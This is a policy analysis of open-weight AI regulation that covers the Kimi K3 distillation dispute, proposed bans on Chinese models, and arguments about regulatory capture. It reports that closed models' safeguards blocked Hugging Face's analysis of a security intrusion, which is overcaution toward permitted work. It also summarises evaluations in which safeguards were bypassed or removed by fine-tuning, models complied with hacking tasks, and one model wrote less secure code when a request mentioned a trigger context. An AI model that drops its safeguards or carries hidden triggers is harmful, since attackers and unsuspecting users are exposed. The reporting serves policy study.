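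### Harms where the output is legal

Much of this enforcement works because the pictures themselves are illegal or because nobody can openly defend them. A child abuse image is itself evidence of a crime, and a payment company that drops a nudify site loses few customers it would want to keep. These conditions don't hold for a program that finds security flaws. The same output can help a criminal break into a hospital and help the hospital repair its network, so a ban on possessing that output would also hinder the people who protect networks.

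British legislators handled that problem for hacking tools in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to supply a tool if the supplier intends it to be used in an offence or believes it is likely to be. Prosecutors must prove that intent or belief, which is easier against someone who sells a stripped version of a model on a criminal forum than against the developer of a general model.

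Some information is also illegal to possess. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, material likely to be useful to a terrorist, and it could apply to a model's instructions for making a weapon. But fingerprint matching, which helps platforms find known abuse images, is far less useful for finding such instructions, because a model can reword them endlessly.

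Removal also comes too late to prevent some harms. Taking down a sexual image within 48 hours can spare the victim further humiliation, but it cannot undo the first viewing. Deleting the code used in a cyberattack does not help a hospital that has already lost its records. Preventing those harms depends more on safeguards before release and defences at the likely targets, especially when anybody can download the model.

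## Chinese open-weight models in the United States

American companies use Chinese open-weight models for lawful work such as answering customers and writing code, but officials in Washington have considered restricting the models. The dispute became public in July 2026, when the White House accused the Beijing company Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3. By early December the government had threatened sanctions but had not banned private companies from using any Chinese model.

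### Kimi K3 and the White House's accusation

Moonshot made K3 available online on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot said only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were more capable overall (Quartz, 2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites three independent rankings that placed K3 first, second and third. It cost far less than comparable American models. *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (Semafor, 2026) attributes a fall in American technology shares to K3's release.

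On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said that it had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models, so as to avoid detection (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). He also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports.

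Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Kratsios defended legitimate distillation as vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) infers that the administration was distinguishing small-scale or authorised distillation from large campaigns that use fraudulent accounts or break American companies' terms. This distinction would let it punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

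Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment at the time, and the main news reports since then have included no detailed rebuttal from the company. China's commerce ministry responded to the threat of sanctions with a statement that refers to "so-called 'distillation'" in CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

### The evidence of distillation

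Kratsios published no account records or other data with the accusation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to this lack of evidence and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. OpenAI would have benefited from the accusation, but its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance.

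The dates also limit what Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5. Because of the export-control order in June, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before K3 appeared. That was long enough to collect its answers for the last stages of training, which can improve a model considerably, but Moonshot must have done most of K3's basic training earlier.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) published the most detailed official account, a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and used data from GPT-4o for the earlier Kimi K2. The six companies allegedly bought much of their access from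 resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from.

The agencies give their conclusions without the underlying records, and some of the details are puzzling. They date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for download. These details do not refute the central accusation, but they are a reason to want to see the records.

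Anthropic has given firmer numbers for its earlier models. In a February 2026 announcement, quoted in part by TechRadar, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it can see its own customers' traffic, so the evidence that Moonshot distilled American models is fairly strong. The evidence that Fable 5 accounts for K3's abilities is much weaker.

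"Theft" is also a legally doubtful description. Breaking a company's terms of use is normally a breach of contract, and American copyright law generally does not protect text that a machine wrote without a human author. The chip accusation does not depend on any of this.

Anthropic's response was mostly technical. It built classifiers to detect distillation in its traffic, tightened checks on the kinds of account the laboratories had abused, and shared technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. The three agencies recommend similar steps, and also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing why.

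### Bans considered and measures taken

Officials had already considered four measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- Commerce considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered a public advisory that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models.
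- The White House considered an order allowing companies to host these models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models.

Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those colleagues later left the government, and K3's release revived the idea of a ban. But Axios' sources also described slower methods, including procurement rules, threats to use the Entity List and public pressure on American companies.

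Commerce has not placed Moonshot on the Entity List. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a government panel had approved listing DeepSeek but the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. Commerce added seven Asian companies to the list in November. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) identifies one as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models. Commerce listed the seven companies because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips, but the rule does not state that any diversion had happened, according to *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

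Putting a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List would probably not cut off American access to its open-weight models, although Axios says it effectively would. The list mainly requires Americans to get a licence before sending goods or technology to a listed company, whereas a download comes from the company. Z.ai has been on the list under its former name, Zhipu, since January 2025, yet Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the OpenAI intrusion in July 2026. A listing could still make it harder for Moonshot to buy chips and might deter cautious customers. Treasury sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to pay or otherwise deal with the company, though the exception for informational materials might protect free downloads.

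Actual bans have mostly covered government equipment. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Device bans can keep government data out of a Chinese company's app but, much like Italy's DeepSeek order, they don't stop a private company from running the weights on its own servers.

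### The November House report

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of a seven-month investigation by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and the chairman of the Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, both Republicans. The report compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

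The report's best evidence concerns three companies that gave the committees documents and briefings. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding platform, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. In the portions of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

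These cases show real and sometimes hidden adoption, but they offer less support for the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)). The chairmen also found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading model site over the past year. Download counts include experiments and automated copying, so they are a poor measure of how much the models are used.

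The two chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, including an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Moolenaar's committee had suggested a similar ban on purchases by agencies and contractors in April 2025, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. As reported, the new recommendations would let a company like Airbnb keep using Qwen for customer support.

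### The harm on record

The chairmen's main example of actual harm comes from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. If so, a model available for download contributed to serious crimes. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models through its own servers, so identifying the model does not show that the attacker ran a private copy. A comparison with other models would also be needed to show that the attacker could not have done the same with a closed one.

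The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said criminals were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

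The warning is strong evidence that attackers benefit from AI, but it does not separate the harm caused by open weights from the harm caused by resold accounts. Attackers who lost access to either one could still use the other. Price also matters, because a cheap hosted model could serve an attacker about as well as a free download, at least until its developer noticed the misuse.

Known cases don't reliably show whether open-weight or proprietary models do more damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. If someone ran a similar attack with a downloaded copy of Kimi, its developer, Moonshot, would have no record of it.

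Government evaluations measure what a model can do, not what people have done with it. In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, and the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Because the American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, the difference had more to do with how DeepSeek trained its model than with publishing the weights.

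CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed quotes their conclusion that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial network access. On harder tests that required turning a flaw into a complete exploit, K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none of 41 tasks, while the leading American models succeeded in 20, according to The Decoder. Openly available models were therefore considerably less useful to a skilled attacker at that point than the best closed ones.

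Open models were better at hacking by autumn, but closed models had improved too. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 and refused none of the hacking tasks, even though no one had tried to bypass its safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Moonshot could have trained the model to refuse more often, and the lack of refusals would be just as dangerous in a closed model with no monitoring.

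Z.ai's newest model provides better evidence about openness itself. The House chairmen cite an assessment in which the model normally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but only 3% to 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. Anyone with the weights and that much money could do the same. An American frontier developer took part in the assessment and has a commercial interest in such findings, but other laboratories can download the model and repeat the tests.

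### What a ban on business use would address

The debate over Chinese models combines four different worries, and a ban on their use by American businesses would affect each of them differently.

| Worry | Likely effect of a ban | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can misuse the models | Very little, since criminals can still download them | Safeguards before release and stronger defences at likely targets |
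| The models contain hidden flaws or bias | Removes them from products, whether or not they are flawed | Independent testing and disclosure of the models inside a product |
| American companies come to depend on a rival state | Ends the dependence by forcing companies to switch | Competitive American open models and plans for replacement |
| American developers lose sales | Probably raises their sales | Lower prices, or trade law where a rival has broken the rules |

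Misuse is the most serious of the four worries if open models keep improving at hacking, but a ban would do the least to prevent it. It would block uses such as Airbnb's customer-service assistant, which posed no hacking threat. A ban could also weaken defences. According to Uren, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its analysis of the OpenAI intrusion. Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware, so no sensitive data left the company, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

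A ban is easier to justify as protection against hidden flaws. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote insecure code in 19% of cases, but in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had done this deliberately, and it could have been an unintended side effect of political training. Testers might miss a deliberately planted flaw if they never tried the input that triggers it, so officials might prefer to exclude a supplier they distrust. That argument is much more persuasive for models used in a power station than for those used for restaurant reviews. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's safeguards and security as mixed, which suggests testing individual models before excluding all models from a country.

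The worry about depending on China is partly about future models. A company can keep running weights it has already downloaded, and the House committees accept that running them in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But the company may need newer versions to stay competitive, and the chairmen note that some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also found a Chinese military tender that called for DeepSeek. The tender shows that the model is useful to China's armed forces, but that usefulness does not give them control over an American company's copy.

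The fourth worry is commercial. Sacks argued in July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source told Axios that every three to five months, these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the administration. Brockman said he had not taken part in any such conversation. American developers may have a fair complaint if rivals copied their models through fraudulent accounts, but banning businesses from using the rivals' models would mainly hurt those businesses. The strongest case for a ban would rest on the risks of hidden flaws and dependence, and narrower rules for sensitive uses could address much of both.

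Several critics of a ban on Chinese models still want regulation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the market. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also from Just Security, rejects both a ban and inaction. Researchers have their own reason to oppose a ban. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed ones.

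### China's draft export controls

A decision in Beijing could also cut off American companies' access to future models. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

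The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not restrict weights that Moonshot or Alibaba has published. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. This would give China some control over a model before its developer uploads it, while the government can still prevent copying. American export law also excludes published technology, including existing open weights, but it lets an American developer put new weights outside the regulations by publishing them.

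China's draft also treats hosted models differently from the American order against Fable 5. It would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to their most advanced models abroad, but would need permission to hand over the models themselves.

The proposal is not final. Until it is, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If officials grant the simplified licences readily, American companies may notice little change. If officials refuse the licences, Airbnb could keep the Qwen models on its servers, but for newer models it would have to turn to another developer or pay for access to ones that Alibaba controls.

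## The July 2026 open letter and the argument that safety rules protect incumbents

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July 2026 asking the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Two days earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5, and some officials wanted to ban Chinese open models. David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic since 2025 of promoting safety rules to keep out competitors, and the accusation revived when the company did not sign the letter.

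### The letter and its growing list of names

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. The signatories also expect more competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and more control for customers, who need not depend on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban because network defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and because outside researchers can find flaws in models they can examine.

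The signatories ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, public investment in datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that unlawful copying of closed models calls for targeted remedies.

Published counts of the signatories differ because the list kept growing. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported 25 on the first day, with neither OpenAI nor Google among them. Both signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The often-repeated figure of 77 comes from PPC Land, whose list already includes both companies. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reported 235 names by 2 August.

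The letter committed its signatories to very little. It does not specify which restrictions would be premature, so a company could sign it and still support compulsory testing. OpenAI signed even though it had joined Anthropic in warning officials about powerful open models.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States has, and he thought it didn't matter whether that government published the weights. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models might carry more of this risk, because developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them.

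Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither danger, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He proposed three other measures:

- Keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling.
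- Deter industrial-scale distillation.
- Require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones.

Chip controls would mainly hurt Chinese developers and the companies that sell to them, including Nvidia. Action against distillation would directly protect Anthropic's product. Compulsory testing is the proposal that would bind American open-weight developers, so the argument that safety rules protect incumbents is mostly about testing.

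Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disagreed that open weights necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a defence takes years. The signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before anyone is hurt. The signatories' approach is more reasonable for ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent and defenders can learn from them, than for an engineered pandemic, where the first demonstrated harm could kill millions of people.

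### Commercial interests on both sides

Nvidia sells the chips that run both open and closed models, and cheap models increase demand for those chips. In March it announced plans to spend $26 billion on open-weight models over five years, according to 吕's *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026). Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, but it also rents servers to customers who run open models. Together AI, Fireworks AI and CoreWeave, which all signed, earn money by running models for others. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among such hosts pushes the price of using an open model towards the cost of the computing. Venture capital firms like Andreessen Horowitz benefit because their start-ups can avoid paying to train a model. DoorDash, another signatory, already uses Chinese open models.

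OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public when the letter appeared. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, cites reports that Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August and that investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. A free model of similar quality would threaten that revenue and valuation. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, described the closed developers missing from the letter's original list as those that would gain most from a crackdown.

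Some companies have interests on both sides. Amazon signed the letter and publishes open models, but it also invests in Anthropic. Sacks has also faced questions about his own interests because he co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology start-ups. Gizmodo reports that he and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings.

### Sacks's accusation

In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Anthropic had just supported California's SB 53. According to The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues.

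Sacks's later statements are more specific. In March 2026 he objected that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group's website, adds that he said Anthropic's motive might be ideological rather than commercial. In July he said that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would also hurt the American companies that build on them, such as Cursor, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)).

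In August an investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei responded that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. According to Kahn, Amodei pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets and for less capable models. He also argued that AI concentrates economic power with or without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. Open weights only partly solve this, since somebody still has to pay for the computers.

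Sacks replied that a federal AI agency would work like a "DMV", the state office where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints.

Sacks's accusation includes a claim about Anthropic's motives and a claim about how safety rules affect competitors. Rules could favor established companies through fixed costs, duties that open models cannot meet, or privileged access to the people writing the rules.

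### Fixed compliance costs

Some compliance costs are roughly the same for a large company and a small one. Both might need a lawyer, a set of tests and someone to write reports. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.008% | 0.008% |
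| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the law could easily ruin the smallest company but would hardly affect one of Anthropic's size. The exemption removes that problem but creates a smaller one, because a company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million suddenly has to pay in full.

Training cost is sometimes a better comparison than revenue. SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A fixed cost of $5 million is less than 5% of that training cost. A company that can raise $100 million for a training run can probably raise another $5 million, so fixed costs are a weaker barrier for frontier developers than for ordinary software companies.

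There are few real estimates of compliance costs. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI, and about €71,400 a year maintaining it. For a company with €10 million in annual revenue, the initial cost would be 2% to 3% of that revenue. But these figures are for uses such as hiring software, and regular outside testing of a frontier model could cost far more. No developer is known to have published what it spends on complying with SB 53. A fixed cost can favour large companies because it takes up a smaller share of their revenue, but nobody has established how much it costs to comply with frontier rules.

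### Duties that published weights cannot meet

A closed developer can cheaply meet a duty to withdraw every copy of its model, but Nvidia could spend its entire $26 billion budget for open models and still fail to meet it. A rule that requires a developer to monitor all users has the same effect.

An exemption for small companies does not solve this. Nvidia and Meta are too large to qualify, so they would have to stop publishing weights. Small businesses that build on those weights would lose their supply, even though the law would not apply to them. An exempt start-up could publish its own model, but if it succeeded, it would outgrow the exemption and have to keep the weights of its next one private.

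Legislators can avoid the problem by limiting such duties to copies the developer controls, as California legislators did when they amended SB 1047. The frontier laws now in force or taking effect in January contain no general duty to withdraw a model, so the objection applies mainly to proposals like the AI Kill Switch Act.

Whether compulsory testing favors closed models depends on what counts as passing. If officials test a model only with its safeguards switched on, an open model can pass even though someone can remove the safeguards afterwards. If officials require safeguards that survive tampering, a closed model can pass because its developer controls access to it, but every open model of similar ability might fail, at least until researchers find safeguards that last. Amodei mentions joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might help.

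A strict test of that kind would disadvantage open developers for a safety reason, since the danger of removal is real. It would become an unjustified barrier if officials applied it to models whose abilities were not dangerous or were already available in models that anyone could download.

### Access to rule-making

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic account of capture, argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Stigler listed what an industry may want from government, including subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, and power over substitutes and complements. Open-weight models are a substitute for what Anthropic sells and a complement to what Nvidia sells, so his theory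 predicts that both companies will lobby.

In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back competition from trucking. He found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them and where railways carried goods over longer distances, which trucks could not yet do well. But limits were also higher where roads were better, as they would be if officials were only trying to protect the roads. The interests of farmers and railways therefore probably mattered, but the rules may also have served a public purpose.

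Research on AI policy suggests that capture could also produce weaker rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews show what these experts fear and which channels of influence they have noticed, but can't measure how often capture happens.

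Access has been unequal, since large companies heard about the White House's unpublished testing framework before smaller ones did. Yet the exemption for open weights went to the side that Nvidia supports, and Anthropic has had a difficult relationship with this administration, which shut off Anthropic's best models in June. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed that anyone alleging capture should show that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused the move. Sacks has shown that Anthropic lobbied for SB 53, but not that the lobbying made the law worse for the public. The law's most demanding duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

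### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The best measurements of how a technology law affects competition come from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and similar services. Throughout 2018 they used software that appeared to be a user in France to visit more than 27,000 popular websites, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

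One week after the law took effect, websites had cut their connections to suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained relative to others. By the end of 2018, both effects had disappeared for the market as a whole, but concentration in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6% higher after an initial rise of 25%.

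Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group, because the law applied to so many websites around the world. They are more confident in the sudden change around the deadline than in the December figures, which other trends could have affected. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues also found rising concentration, using data from more than 110,000 websites over 18 months. This agreement makes it more likely that the short-term effect was real.

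*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared then fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so the missing apps were not all worthless. The paper estimates, using an economic model of the market, that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

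The estimate of exits is probably too high. In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), researchers objected that the study had no control condition and thought other factors might better explain the disappearances. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven reported removing an app because of the law's requirements and costs. This is more direct evidence that the law caused some exits, though the survey reached only developers who had stayed in business.

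These findings transfer only partly to AI safety law. The GDPR applies to companies of all sizes and limits how they earn money from personal data. Frontier AI laws exempt most developers and don't place similar limits on how companies earn money. An app that one person wrote in a month is also much easier to abandon than a model that cost $100 million.

The websites' behaviour may be a better guide. They kept well-known suppliers, possibly because these seemed legally safer. A business choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a large closed developer that promises to pay if something goes wrong. This could hurt open-weight developers even under a law that exempts them.

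### A formal model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference, uses game theory to examine the question. In the game, a developer chooses how open to make a general model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company then adapts the model, and the two share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of openness, θ, and imposes a cost, p, on any developer that falls short of it. This resembles the EU's approach, which exempts open-source developers from some paperwork.

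The developer is indifferent between staying closed and opening up to the required level when

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, α₀ is the model's original performance, and α₁ is its performance after adaptation. ε is the reputational benefit of openness, and c is the cost of running the model. If p is lower than the right-hand side, the developer stays closed and pays.

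For example, suppose α₀ and α₁ are fixed at 1, δ at 0.5, ε at 0.1 and c at 0.01. A closed developer then earns 0.49 before any penalty, and opening up to level θ reduces this by 1.39θ.

| Required openness (θ) | Penalty (p) | Earnings if closed | Earnings if open enough | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | Stay closed and pay |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.21 | Open up |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.62 | Stay closed and pay |
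| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.11 | −0.62 | Do not release the model |

A strict definition of openness can therefore make the policy fail, because the developer may pay the penalties without changing anything or take the model off the market. In the full version, the companies bargain over δ, and the second company chooses α₁. Qiu and colleagues find that regulation can sometimes benefit both companies when the original model is weak. When it is strong, the developer loses more of the revenue it would earn by keeping the model closed, so openness mostly transfers money from the developer to the company adapting the model.

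This suggests that the EU's exemption will rarely persuade a leading laboratory to publish its weights, because avoiding the paperwork is worth much less than selling a closed model. But Qiu and colleagues' model leaves out safety risks and competition between several developers, as they acknowledge, so it can't show whether a safety rule protects incumbents.

### Developers' decisions since 2025

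No published study isolates the effect of AI safety law on the entry or exit of developers. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026 and covers few companies. The ideal study would compare developers just above and just below its thresholds, but too few are close enough for a reliable comparison. Many of the new open-weight models released in 2026 come from China, and most of the new models appear to fall below the law's compute threshold, so their steady release doesn't prove the law harmless.

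Companies have given several reasons for withholding or delaying weights. OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. That month Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the safety risks of very advanced AI. Z.ai also delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work. None of these companies said a safety law had forced its decision. The Manhattan Institute adds a commercial reason, saying that leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

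The clearest case of a company blaming regulation is Meta's in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing models from Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 gave companies based in the EU no rights to such models. However, Meta's dispute with European regulators was largely about using people's posts as training data, so the case is evidence about privacy law rather than safety rules. Meta also had an interest in presenting the rules as harmful.

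A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, because it may cite safety when it wants to protect its revenue, or regulation when its product is not ready.

### Proposed remedies

Mishcon de Reya calls capability thresholds the right structure, because they exempt small developers whose models pose little danger, but says AI laboratories should not set them alone. A fixed threshold, however, gradually covers smaller and more open developers as the technology spreads. A law requiring testing for any model that can hack as well as Claude Mythos 5 would have covered only a few large closed developers in June 2026, but by November it would also have covered Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would spare these developers, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as the ones regulators worried about a few months earlier.

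Exemptions based on company size are simpler to administer. PPC Land reports that in 2025 Anthropic proposed transparency rules that would apply only to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. Such an exemption removes fixed costs for small developers, but a small company can still publish a dangerous model. A law could reduce that risk by exempting small companies from paperwork while requiring them to test their most capable models.

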